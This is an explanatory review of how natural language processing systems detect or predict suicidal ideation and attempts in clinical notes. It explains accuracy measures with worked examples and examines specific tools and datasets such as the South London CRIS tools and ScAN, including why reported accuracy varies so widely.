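# Reported accuracy of NLP systems for detecting suicidality in clinical notes, and why the results vary so widely

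## What the systems look for and how accuracy is measured

Clinicians record most of what they learn about a patient's suicidal thoughts and acts in free text. For more than a decade, researchers have built natural language processing (NLP) systems, programs that analyse written language, to find this information in health records or to estimate from it which patients will later attempt or die by suicide. The reported accuracy of these systems ranges from almost perfect to too low to be of much use.

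The most common measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect system. *Identifying and Predicting Intentional Self-Harm in Electronic Health Record Clinical Notes* (Obeid, Dahne and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUC of 0.999 for recognising self-harm in notes from around the time it happened. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) reported AUCs between 0.511 and 0.644 for models that ranked US veterans by their likelihood of dying by suicide, using only the text of earlier notes. The systems had different tasks, and better technology can't explain the gap, because the lower figures are six years newer and come mostly from more advanced language models. Comparing any two figures in this field requires knowing what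 each system's task was, what text it worked on, and which of half a dozen measures was used.

### What counts as suicidality

"Suicidality" covers suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, and some studies also include self-harm without any wish to die. NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide. *About Suicide Prevention*, from the US public health agency CDC, defines suicide as death from injuring oneself with the intent to die, and a suicide attempt as harming oneself with any intent to end one's life but not dying. NIMH's definition of an attempt is broader because it also includes potentially injurious acts that cause no injury.

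Intentional self-harm is a wider category than attempted suicide. The definition in *Terms used in this guideline*, from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the English health service, covers any intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the apparent purpose. Suicidal intent distinguishes an attempt from other self-harm, but it often cannot be established. The CDC's uniform definitions, reproduced by the US Indian Health Service (IHS), have a separate category for acts where the evidence leaves suicidal intent unclear.

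Many surveillance systems report self-harm and suicide attempts together as "suicide attempts". *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, a study of US children and adolescents, did the same. A group of US state health departments, however, had inherited a search query called "Suicide Attempt" and decided to change the name. They called its successor, in the Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository, *Self Harm v1* (2026) because most of the diagnostic codes in it do not specify whether the person meant to die.

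The targets also differ widely in how common they are. The CDC estimates that in 2024, 14.3 million US adults seriously thought about suicide, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. That year, 48,824 people of all ages died by suicide, or roughly one for every 290 adults who had serious thoughts of it. A system that found all of those adults would therefore still be very far from identifying who would die.

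Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and deaths by suicide are documented differently in clinical records. A clinician who asks about suicidal thoughts usually writes down the answer, and a patient who comes to hospital after an overdose gets pages of notes about it. When a patient dies by suicide at home, the clinical record may not mention the death. Researchers who study deaths therefore take the outcome from death records and the text from whatever clinicians wrote beforehand, which may have been about an unrelated problem, such as a knee injury.

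### What is in a clinical note

A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes in a patient's electronic health record. The word covers documents with little in common:

| Type of note | Who writes it, and when | What it is for | Usual length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage line or chief complaint | A nurse or other emergency staff, on arrival | Sorting patients by urgency | A few words to a few sentences |
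| Progress note | Any treating clinician, after a contact or a shift | Recording changes and keeping colleagues informed | A few lines to a page or so |
| Psychiatric admission note | A psychiatrist or trainee, at the start of a stay | Full history, mental state, risk and plan | Often several pages |
| Discharge summary | A hospital doctor, at the end of a stay | Telling the next clinician what happened | One page to several |

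Short notes give a system little information. In an extreme case, *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* (Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González, 2026) used answers from first interviews. Their average length ranged from 32 to 42 words across patient groups, and many were about things like the patient's temper or opinion of the opposite sex. Long notes are difficult because they mix the present with the past. One page of an admission note may mention this week's overdose, another from ten years ago, an uncle's suicide and a denial of any current thoughts of suicide.

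The wording of passages about suicidality also varies with the purpose of the text. In *Before the Labels*, Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared such passages in different parts of hospital records. They detected no negation, reference to the past or expression of doubt around 84% of the passages in discharge summaries, compared with 50% in sections on the history of the present illness. A system trained on one kind of text could well perform worse on the other, although Garg and colleagues did not test this.

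Many notes contain nothing relevant to suicidality. Levy and colleagues found that many of the notes in the veterans' records they studied were procedural or administrative. Recurring words among lower-risk patients included "refill", "tablet" and "wound". A note combines what the patient chose to disclose, what the clinician observed, what earlier records contained and what the institution requires staff to write. If a patient successfully hides suicidal thoughts, the note may contain no sign of them.

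### Why researchers do not rely on diagnostic codes

Health services already assign International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes to visits for billing and statistics. Counting these codes is much easier than analysing prose, but clinicians often record suicidality in the notes without entering a code for it.

*Monitoring Suicidal Patients in Primary Care Using Electronic Health Records* (Anderson, Pace and colleagues, 2015) examined records from 1998 to 2011 for 15,761 US primary care patients with a new episode of depression. A keyword system found suicidal ideation in the notes of 1,025 patients, but only 30 of them (3%) had a matching code. It found suicide attempts in the notes of 86 patients, of whom 16 (19%) had a matching code.

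The 3% is probably somewhat too low, because the keyword system sometimes flagged patients wrongly. When the researchers checked it by hand, it had flagged about 4% to 9% of the records without suicidality. Applied to some 15,000 patients, even the lower rate would produce more than 500 false flags, about half of the 1,025. The higher rate would produce more than 1,025, so the rates from the check can't apply exactly to these patients. If half the flagged patients had no ideation in their notes, the share with a code rises to about 6%, which is still a huge undercount.

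Coding has also improved since then. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events*, a US cohort study, cites research that found self-injury was coded more completely and accurately after the country switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. In *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, ICD-10 codes identified 105 of the 144 children's emergency visits in which reviewers found suicidal ideation, or 73%. The same codes marked 98 visits in which the reviewers found none. Emergency department staff expect to code crises, so the 73% there does not contradict the 3% in primary care. How much the codes miss depends a lot on the setting and the year.

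### How the systems work

*Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026) reviewed 101 studies from 2021 to 2025, covering psychiatry in general with suicide as one topic among many. Of these studies, 36 used hand-written rules, 34 combined rules with machine learning, 15 used deep learning, 10 used older kinds of machine learning and 6 used large language models.

**Keyword rules.** A rule-based system has a list of terms and conditions on the words around them. For example, the *Self Harm* query from the Syndromic Surveillance Knowledge Repository selects an emergency visit if the chief complaint combines a word such as "tried" or "intentional" with one such as "overdose". It then excludes visits with a denial or one of many unrelated phrases, such as those about shooting pain, food poisoning, the end of battery life or hanging a deer, unless a diagnostic code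 already qualifies the visit. An earlier version also paired "attempt" with "cut", until testers noticed that this selected people who had cut a finger while cooking.

Denials are the serious problem, because clinicians routinely ask about suicide and the answer is often no. In *Don't Let Notes Be Misunderstood*, Gkotsis, Velupillai and colleagues (2016) collected 6,066 sentences containing some form of the word "suicide" from mental health records. Of these, 51.5% were negative, such as "denies suicidal thoughts", so a plain word search would wrongly flag more than half of them. NegEx, an early negation algorithm still in wide use, checks up to six words on either side of the term for a cue such as "not". It also has lists of phrases that only look like negations, such as "no increase", and of words that limit how far a negation reaches, such as "except". This method misses sentences like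 "Low risk of suicide based on current mental state", which contains no negation but which a clinician may well take as a no.

**Bag-of-words classifiers** count how often each word occurs in a note, usually giving less weight to words that occur in most notes. A statistical model, such as a logistic regression or a large set of decision trees, then learns from labelled examples which counts go with suicidality, so nobody has to write rules. The method needs little computation and is often hard to outperform, but it ignores word order. "Denies suicidal ideation but reports overdose" and "reports suicidal ideation but denies overdose" have identical counts. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well recovers some of the lost information, since "denies suicidal" is a different pair from "reports suicidal".

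**Neural networks over word vectors.** A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. An algorithm such as word2vec sets the numbers by learning to predict which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Obeid and colleagues trained vectors of 200 numbers on more than 800,000 clinical notes, and several misspellings got vectors close to those of the correct spellings, which helps with text typed in a hurry. A neural network takes the sequence of vectors as input. In a convolutional network, small filters slide along the text and respond to patterns of perhaps three to five words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response and computes a probability from them all. It can therefore use word order within a short phrase, but no single filter covers both a suicide-related term and a "denies" twenty words before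 it. Recurrent networks process the words one after another and carry a running summary forward, which in principle helps with longer distances.

**Language models.** Models based on the transformer architecture compute a representation of each word from all the other words in the passage, so "attempt" is represented differently in "suicide attempt" and "attempt to call the patient". Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text. Researchers can then *fine-tune* it, which means continuing the training on labelled clinical notes to adapt the model's internal weights to the task. They can also *prompt* it, which means describing the task in ordinary language, perhaps with a few examples, without changing the weights. Prompting needs few or no labelled notes, but the result can depend on how the researcher words the request. Levy and colleagues took a middle course. They left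 the language models unchanged, used them only to convert each note into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a conventional classifier on those numbers. One of their models accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they cut longer notes into overlapping chunks and averaged the results.

### Scoring a system

Researchers score a system by comparing its output with a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. The label may come from human chart review, diagnostic codes or death records. Mistakes in the label affect every measure below.

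Take an invented set of 1,000 notes, of which 100 document suicidality. The system flags 125 notes, 80 of them correctly.

| | Suicidality documented | Not documented | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | 80 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) | 125 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 false negatives (FN) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 875 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The common measures are different ways of dividing these four numbers:

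| Measure | Formula | Here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 855 / 900 = 0.95 |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 0.64 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) | 0.71 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so a nurse working through a list of alerts will notice when it is low. It falls when true cases are rarer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a low value of either pulls it down. It ignores true negatives. Plain accuracy, the share of all notes that the system classifies correctly, is 93.5% here, but a system that never flagged anything would score 90%.

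Most learned systems do not output a yes or a no. They give each note a score, and the researchers pick a threshold above which a note counts as flagged. Suppose the matrix above came from a middling threshold, and see what happens to the same scores when the threshold moves:

| Threshold | TP | FP | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
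| Middle | 80 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| High | 50 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more true cases but produces 135 more false alarms. Those false alarms are easier to justify if a flag leads to a phone call than if it leads to an involuntary assessment. Changing only the threshold moves the system's F1 score between 0.51 and 0.71.

AUC avoids the choice of threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold, and AUC is the area beneath it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive note has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

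AUC = P(score of positive > score of negative) + ½ × P(scores equal)

Joining the three points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.94. This means the system scores the positive note higher in about 84,600 of the 90,000 possible pairs of one positive and one negative note (100 × 900). Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the AUC is the same for all three rows.

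The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does the same for precision and sensitivity. A common way to compute it is to go down through the thresholds and add up precision, weighting each value by the sensitivity gained at that step:

AUPRC = Σ (sensitivityₖ − sensitivityₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

With the three thresholds above, plus a last one that flags every note, this comes to about 0.67. Random scores would get about 0.10 on this measure, the share of positives in the sample, and 0.5 on AUC. The AUC of 0.94 and the 0.67 therefore describe the same ranking of the same notes, and the second looks worse mainly because it accounts for how many of the flagged notes are false alarms.

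A keyword rule normally outputs only yes or no, which gives a single point on the ROC curve. Studies of keyword rules tend to report precision, sensitivity and F1, while studies of predictive models tend to report AUC, the area under that curve. Much of the literature therefore can't be compared on one scale.

### Detection, prediction and the unit of analysis

Detection means finding suicidality that somebody has already documented, which a careful human reader could also find in the text. Prediction means estimating from earlier notes whether an attempt or a death will happen later, and those notes may contain no sign of it. The same software can do both, and authors use "identify patients at risk" for both, so the dates of the notes are a better guide to which task a study tested than the paper's title. If a study described as predictive includes notes from the crisis itself or from after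 the event, it is partly doing detection, and its AUC will be higher as a result.

Studies also differ in their unit of analysis, meaning what the researchers count as one item. Gkotsis and colleagues scored single sentences, while Anderson and colleagues counted patients. The *Self Harm* query selects visits, and other studies score individual mentions, whole notes or hospital stays. Levy and colleagues trained their models on notes but averaged the scores of each patient's notes before calculating the AUC.

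Measured accuracy can change a great deal depending on whether results are counted by note or by patient. Suppose five notes document a patient's overdose and the system flags only one of them. Sensitivity is 0.20 by note but 1.00 by patient, if one flag is enough to count the patient as detected. False alarms also accumulate across a patient's notes. If errors were independent, a system with a specificity of 0.99 per note would have a 33% chance of raising at least one false flag for a patient with 40 harmless notes (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so errors are not independent and the actual chance would probably be lower.

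## Psychiatric records in South London: finding mentions of ideation and attempts

The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust provides mental health care to four London boroughs with about 1.3 million residents and has kept electronic records across all its services since 2006. Researchers can search de-identified copies through the Clinical Record Interactive Search (CRIS) system, which held the records of about 250,000 patients by 2018.

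Fernandes, Dutta and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database*, described two tools for CRIS, one to find patients who had ever had suicidal thoughts and one to find patients who had ever attempted suicide. A mention of an overdose twenty years ago could therefore count as a correct hit.

### A rule for ideation and a classifier for attempts

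Both tools work on event notes, in which staff record day-to-day contacts, and on correspondence, which includes letters and completed questionnaires. Most of these documents have nothing to do with suicide, so the researchers kept only those with relevant terms. This left 188,843 documents for ideation and 542,769 for attempts. For each tool, they used 500 examples for development and 500 for testing.

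The ideation tool is a set of hand-written rules:

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Find sentences with a word starting with "suicid" and a word starting with "ideat".
3. Compare the sentence with two lists of negation terms. If it contains one, count the mention as negated, and otherwise as ideation.

This search is narrow. The test leaves out sentences like "she wants to end it all", so missing them does not lower the measured sensitivity. Fernandes and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that "suicidal ideation" is the standard clinical term and that clinicians record it along with phrases such as "suicidal thoughts".

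Attempts have no such standard phrase, so the second tool combines a longer list of terms with machine learning:

1. Compile the terms from the research literature, from clinicians' suggestions and from 150 documents about patients whose risk forms recorded an attempt.
2. Retrieve every passage that contains one of the terms.
3. Classify each passage with a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two classes of labelled examples. Its inputs are the word stems and parts of speech around the term, plus the output of ConText, an algorithm with hand-written rules for whether a statement is negated, in the past or about somebody else.
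4. Apply a filter that removes headings, questionnaire titles and some negated phrases.

The researchers added the filter after a trial on 100 passages, in which a third of the flags were wrong. Most of the wrong flags were on neutral text, such as the heading "Past suicide attempts" or a printed question on a form.

For the reference labels, two senior psychiatrists and the lead author agreed on rules and applied them independently. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85 for ideation and 0.86 for attempts. The unit of analysis was a single mention in its context. The last three rows below follow from the published counts:

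| | Ideation | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True mentions found | 265 | 381 |
| True mentions missed | 37 | 7 |
| Other mentions wrongly flagged | 24 | 79 |
| Other mentions correctly left unflagged | 174 | 33 |
| Sensitivity, as published | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| Precision, as published | 91.7% | 82.8% |
| Specificity | 87.9% | 29.5% |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 score from flagging every mention | 0.75 | 0.87 |

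The two tools have the same F1 score, but the attempt tool is barely better than flagging every mention. In its test set, 388 of the 500 mentions (78%) were real attempts, so flagging them all would have given a precision of 78%. Of the 112 mentions that were not attempts, the tool wrongly flagged 79. Fernandes and colleagues reported only precision and sensitivity, neither of which measures the share of non-attempts wrongly flagged.

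It is also unclear how much the filter helped. Precision rose from 66.7% in the trial to 82.8% in the final test, while sensitivity stayed at about 98%. The trial's percentages fit only one set of counts for 100 passages: 58 true positives, 29 false positives, 1 false negative and 12 true negatives. These counts give a specificity of 29%, the same as in the final test. The share of real attempts rose from 59% to 78%, which is enough to explain the whole rise in precision. The filter may have caused this by removing headings before the final scoring. That would help anyone using the output, but the classifier got no better at telling apart the mentions that remained. The trial had only 41 negative passages, so the match in specificity could be partly luck.

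### Sentences that cause errors

The typical errors are easiest to see in examples. These sentences are invented:

| Problem | Sentence | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrecognised denial | "Suicidal ideation: nil." | If "nil" is not on the list of negation terms, the tool flags a denial. |
| Negation of something else | "Could not sleep because of suicidal ideation." | A rule that accepts any negation in the sentence discards a true mention. |
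| Past event | "Took an overdose at 15, nothing since." | The flag is right for lifetime history and wrong for current risk. |
| Another person | "Her brother attempted suicide in March." | The attempt was not the patient's. |
| Hypothetical statement | "Call the crisis team if suicidal ideation develops." | Nothing has happened yet. |
| Template text | "Previous suicide attempts: ____" | The words belong to the form. |

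Denials have remained the main difficulty. According to the trust's current catalogue of tools, CRIS NLP Service's *Library of production-ready applications* (2026), most of the ideation tool's false positives come from negations as simple as "denies ideation". Gkotsis and colleagues had built a more elaborate method for the same records. It works out which words a negation applies to by using a parse tree, a diagram of how the words in a sentence group into phrases. The method classified 91.9% of about 6,000 sentences correctly, but it depends on a list of negation terms and on sentences that a parser can analyse, and clinicians often write in fragments.

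In the catalogue's test, the ideation tool's precision was 81% when past ideation counted as correct. However, 16.1% of the positive mentions concerned only past ideation. If the same proportion applied to the tool's correct flags, its precision would be about 68% (0.81 × 0.839) for a user who wanted only current ideation.

Some documents are hard for people to classify too. Nine in the attempt test described self-harm that was apparently not a suicide attempt, or not clearly one. In one, the patient wanted to die but told staff that her overdose was not an attempt. The annotation rules determine whether flagging such a document is an error, and other research groups use different rules.

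### Adolescents with autism and patients with eating disorders

In *Detection of Suicidality in Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (2018), Downs, Velupillai and colleagues expected notes on autistic teenagers to contain more reports from parents and carers, more deliberation about whether some behaviour was suicidal, and more of the patient's own words, such as "I just want to end it", than notes on teenagers without autism. They planned the study around these expectations but did not compare the two groups to test them.

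The researchers started from the parse-tree method and made two changes. Senior clinicians wrote new rules for what counted as suicidality in this group, and the researchers added expressions such as "kill himself", "end her life" and "want to die" to the search terms. To find these expressions, an annotator went through all of the about 2,400 documents for 100 randomly chosen patients, instead of only those with the word "suicide". Fewer than 3% of the documents mentioned suicidality, even counting denials.

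The same annotator then did this for another 100 patients to test the search. The extended tool found 56 of the 64 documents that mentioned suicidality (88%) and 21 of the 22 patients who had such a document. This test is harder than that of Fernandes and colleagues because a mention in unexpected wording counts as a miss. The result also partly supports their defence of a narrow search. Clinicians described suicidal behaviour in many ways, but they usually used some form of the word "suicide" somewhere in the record.

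Another test measured how well the tool distinguished positive mentions from denials. It covered 500 patients and 4,911 documents, all of which the tool had selected as mentioning suicidality. The researchers labelled a document positive if it had at least as many positive mentions as negated ones, so that one misclassified question or reference to the past would not decide the label. Precision for positive documents was 0.86 and sensitivity was 0.91, but the sensitivity excludes documents that the search missed. If the search misses positive documents as often as other documents, the two steps together find about 80% of positive documents (0.88 × 0.91).

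Downs and colleagues examined ten of the documents that the tool had wrongly labelled positive. In some, the tool had missed a negation, as in "Nil suicidal", or a "denied" at the start of a long list of symptoms. In others, the majority rule failed, for example when a repeated sentence about past suicidal thoughts outweighed a denial. The tool counted one document as a denial even though staff had recorded that they could not assess suicidal ideation because the patient had left the room.

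Cliffe, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2021), in *Using natural language processing to extract self-harm and suicidality data*, applied existing tools to the records of patients with eating disorders. They rechecked the tools on 500 documents but did not write a new vocabulary for this group. The tools had flagged 100 of the documents for suicidality, 100 for self-harm, 100 for both and 200 for neither. For positive suicidality, precision was 0.80 and sensitivity 0.82, both lower than in the autism study; for self-harm, they were 0.96 and 0.91. The tools almost always identified whether a mention of suicidality was about the patient or somebody else (precision 0.98), but only 58% of the documents they labelled non-suicidal were labelled correctly.

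The lower scores do not show that notes about eating disorders are harder to classify, because the two studies used different coders and different kinds of documents. Downs and colleagues tested only documents that mentioned suicidality, whereas 200 of the 500 documents here had no flags. Still, South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust does not assume that a tool that works for one group will work for another. Its *Adapting and validating a natural language processing tool* describes a project to adapt a self-harm tool for pregnant women and new mothers and to test it again before using it for others, including children.

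### From mentions to patients

Researchers usually want to know which patients have been suicidal, and they often count a patient as positive after a single flag. Take the ideation tool of Fernandes and colleagues, which flags 88% of true mentions and 12% of the others. If errors on different mentions are independent:

P(flag a patient with *k* true mentions) = 1 − 0.12ᵏ

P(flag a patient with *n* denials and no ideation) = 1 − 0.88ⁿ

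With two true mentions, the chance of finding the patient is already 99%. But a patient who has denied suicidal ideation at five appointments has a 47% chance of a false flag, and after ten appointments it is 72%. Now imagine 50 patients with six true mentions each and 40 patients with five denials each. The mix of mentions is about the same as in the published test, yet the results by patient look quite different:

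| | By mention | By patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The independence assumption is too strong, since a tool that misclassifies a copied sentence once will do so every time. If the tool instead got all of a patient's mentions right or all of them wrong, sensitivity and specificity by patient would both stay at 0.88. Real records probably fall between these two extremes. In the autism study's search test, 13 of about 2,370 documents with no mention of suicidality were falsely flagged. At 24 documents per patient, independent errors would have led to false flags for about 10 of the 78 patients with no mention at all. Only 5 were falsely flagged, which suggests that errors cluster by patient, although the numbers are small.

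In the same study's larger test, sensitivity rose from 0.91 by document to 0.96 by patient, while specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.62. The tool wrongly flagged 50 of the 131 patients who had no positive documents. Precision hardly changed (0.86 by document and 0.87 by patient), but only because positives were more common among patients (74%) than among documents (62%).

In their main result, Cliffe and colleagues found at least one positive mention of suicidality in the records of 4,764 of 7,434 patients with eating disorders (64%). They argued that the tools' weakness with denials was unlikely to matter much, since one positive mention was enough, and that having many documents per patient made up for missed mentions. The second argument is sound, but the first overlooks that the tools misread some denials as positive mentions. One such error can be enough to count a patient wrongly, and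 patients had about 150 documents each on average. The true share could well be lower than 64%, but the validation can't show by how much because it scored documents rather than patients. The tools also didn't record when the suicidality occurred, so some of it may have preceded the eating disorder.

### The tools in 2026

The trust's catalogue, last updated in July 2026, still includes a tool for suicidal ideation, but the tool now uses machine learning instead of hand-written rules. On 100 documents retrieved with the keyword "ideation", its precision was 81% and its sensitivity 87%. Precision was lower than in the 2018 test, but the old rules were not necessarily better, because the keyword also retrieves phrases such as "paranoid ideation", which that test excluded from the start. In an earlier check of 30 documents that the tool had flagged, one per patient, precision was 97%, and in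 a check of 100 flagged notes from child and adolescent services it was 87%. Accuracy can differ between groups of patients, but these samples are too small to tell whether that explains the difference.

The CRIS NLP Service has no tool for suicide attempts in production, though it has other tools in development. Its catalogue instead has tools for particular acts. One finds overdoses, whatever the patient's stated intent, with a precision of 92%. Another finds self-injury with a precision of 84%, but its annotation rules exclude suicide attempts. A sentence like "the patient attempted suicide", with no method mentioned, therefore falls outside both definitions. The catalogue gives no sensitivity for either tool.

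Timing remains difficult even for newer models. Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (*Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, 2026) used the CRIS database of a different trust, Oxford Health, and prompted a language model running inside the health service's secure computing environment. They tested it on 268 notes from a sample chosen to contain a lot of self-harm. Precision and sensitivity were both 0.92 for any self-harm, but fell to 0.84 and 0.75 for self-harm within the previous 90 days. The model missed about a quarter of the 51 notes that recorded a recent episode.

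## The ScAN dataset: how annotation rules decide what counts as correct

ScAN (Suicide Attempt and Ideation Events) is a set of labelled hospital notes available to other researchers. Several groups have therefore used the same labels, and one has examined how they were produced. Bhanu Pratap Singh Rawat and three colleagues released ScAN in 2022, using notes from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of more than 40,000 critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. ScAN covers 12,759 notes from 697 hospital stays by 669 patients. An annotator marked 19,690 spans of text about suicide attempts or suicidal ideation.

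### The labels and the first system

| Label | Suicide attempt | Suicidal ideation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | The notes document an attempt. | The notes document suicidal thoughts. |
| Negative | The harm was not an attempt, for example an overdose diagnosed as accidental. | The notes record that there were no such thoughts. |
| Unsure | The notes do not settle whether it was an attempt. | (not used) |
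| Neutral | No mention. | No mention. |

ScAN labels both spans of text and whole hospital stays. *Enhancing Suicide Risk Classification* (Mai, Le and colleagues, 2026) explains that annotators first used all the notes from a stay to judge how likely a suicide attempt was, then labelled the sentences to match. Two nearly identical sentences about an overdose can therefore have different labels. In one stay reproduced in the paper, a woman lost consciousness after an overdose, and her discharge summary lists several earlier suicide attempts. A nurse's note from the next day records her insisting that she had not tried to kill herself. The sentence about the overdose does not contain enough information to choose between "positive" and "unsure".

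ScAN's creators also released a system called ScANER, which works in two steps:

1. **Retrieve the evidence.** A transformer model goes through the notes in passages of about 20 sentences and picks out those about an attempt or ideation.
2. **Label the stay.** A second model combines the retrieved passages, weighting some more than others, and assigns the stay one label for attempts and one for ideation.

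The ScAN paper reports an F1 score of 0.83 for retrieving evidence. For labelling hospital stays, it reports macro F1 scores of 0.78 for attempts and 0.60 for ideation. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a label with 18 examples counts as much as one with 199. The lower score for ideation may be partly due to a lack of examples, since ScAN has about 13,500 labelled sentences on attempts and only about 1,500 on ideation.

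Mai and colleagues later reached 0.93 for attempts. Their system classifies each sentence separately, then applies a hand-written rule to all the sentences from the same stay that it labelled positive or unsure. If any of them contains a phrase such as "suicide attempt" or "intentional overdose", with no word such as "history" or "deny", they all become positive. Otherwise they all become unsure. This imitates how the annotators judged the stay first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching ScAN's annotation method, and that part would not carry over to notes labelled in another way.

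### Choosing stays by diagnostic code

Garg and colleagues argue that ScAN's labels reflect design choices and are not a neutral record of who was suicidal. They analysed the wording of the labelled spans but trained no classifier, so the effects on accuracy they describe are predictions that nobody has yet tested on ScAN.

ScAN uses diagnostic codes for suicide and overdose to select hospital stays, but not to label them. It therefore misses patients whose suicidal behaviour nobody coded. These patients are probably a smaller share than in the primary care records that Anderson and colleagues studied, because a hospital is more likely to code an overdose that put someone in intensive care.

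Selecting stays by code probably makes the positive ones easier to recognise. These patients were physically very ill, and ScAN has on average 28 labelled spans per stay. A system can therefore miss many spans and still label the stay correctly. About 61% of the attempt spans that Garg and colleagues analysed concern poisoning with medicines. A system could do well on ScAN by learning overdose vocabulary but do badly in an outpatient clinic, where patients may mention an attempt only in passing.

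The same selection makes the other stays harder, because many of them also involve an overdose. Mai and colleagues' system labelled one accidental drug overdose as a suicide attempt although the notes had no sign of self-harm. To reflect the fact that most hospital stays have nothing to do with suicide, both they and ScAN's creators added neutral stays from the rest of MIMIC-III. The F1 scores show how much this matters:

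| Label of the stay | ScANER, with added stays | Mai and colleagues, with added stays | Mai and colleagues, without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Negative or unsure | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Neutral | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.78** | **0.93** | **0.73** |

The last two columns describe the same system. With the added stays, its test set had 199 neutral stays. The published scores are consistent with only four of these coming from the original dataset. The system labelled one of those four correctly, along with all 195 added stays. Adding these easy stays raised the macro F1 score by 0.20 without any change in how the system handled difficult patients. The score of 0.73 without them is also unstable, because one more correct label among the original four would have raised it to about 0.83.

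The test with added stays is closer to real use for a hospital that wants to screen every admission, but the added stays are irrelevant to determining which overdoses were suicide attempts.

The ScANER figures also apparently come from a different test set, so the comparison is less direct than it looks in the table. Mai and colleagues' test set had 18 negative or unsure stays. ScANER's sensitivity for that label was 0.58, but finding 10 of 18 stays gives 0.56 and finding 11 gives 0.61. Mai and colleagues' sensitivity of 0.83 corresponds to 15 of 18 stays, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.94.

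Starting from codes was practical because few notes mention suicidal behaviour. In *Parameter Efficient Transfer Learning for Suicide Attempt and Ideation Detection*, Rawat and Yu (2022) searched 99,736 notes from the University of Pittsburgh for phrases about suicidal behaviour and found 220 that mentioned an attempt or ideation. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 450 random notes to find one relevant note, and a random sample the size of ScAN would have contained fewer than 30.

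### Merging "unsure" with "negative"

ScAN has separate labels for "unsure" and "negative", but ScANER combines them. Mai and colleagues describe their task as having four categories but also score these two together.

Merging the unsure and negative labels can raise a score because confusing them no longer counts as an error. It can also hide poor performance on one of them. Of the 18 stays in Mai and colleagues' merged category, 12 were unsure and 6 were negative. Fifteen correct answers could mean that the system recognised all the negative stays and 9 of the unsure ones, or all the unsure stays and only 3 of the negative ones. The second result would be poor for patients whose notes clearly describe an accident. Merging can also lower a score, because a model has to learn one label for two fairly different kinds of text.

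Garg and colleagues found signs of that difference. Their word search found an expression of doubt, such as "possibly" or "unclear", near 17.1% of the unsure spans and 1.7% of the spans coded as intentional self-harm. They recommend keeping "unsure" as a separate label, or at least publishing the score for each part of the merged category. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects more broadly that treating variation in labels as noise assumes there is one correct answer. The notes may not contain a single correct answer when a patient cannot remember an overdose.

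Still, ScAN's creators probably could not have trained a useful model on the negative stays alone. Mai and colleagues count only 39 in the whole dataset, 29 of them in the training set. Publishing separate test scores would have taken almost no effort, although a score based on six stays would not have been very informative.

### Past events and different parts of the record

A span labelled as present ideation may describe suicidal thoughts from the patient's past. Garg and colleagues found historical markers, such as "history of", "prior" or "years ago", in 27.8% of the 897 spans with this label. They predict that a system trained on these labels would learn to treat old suicidal thoughts as current. This might not lower the system's score on ScAN, because the test labels have the same feature. The problem would appear when somebody used the system to find patients who are suicidal now.

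The 27.8% comes from searching for words within a three-sentence window, so it may include cases where "history of" refers to another condition, such as asthma. Garg and colleagues also ran ConText, which is designed to identify what each marker refers to and is used in one of the South London tools. It found historical markers for 12.5% of the same spans. They call their estimates of variation in wording a likely lower bound, but the 27.8% could just as well be too high.

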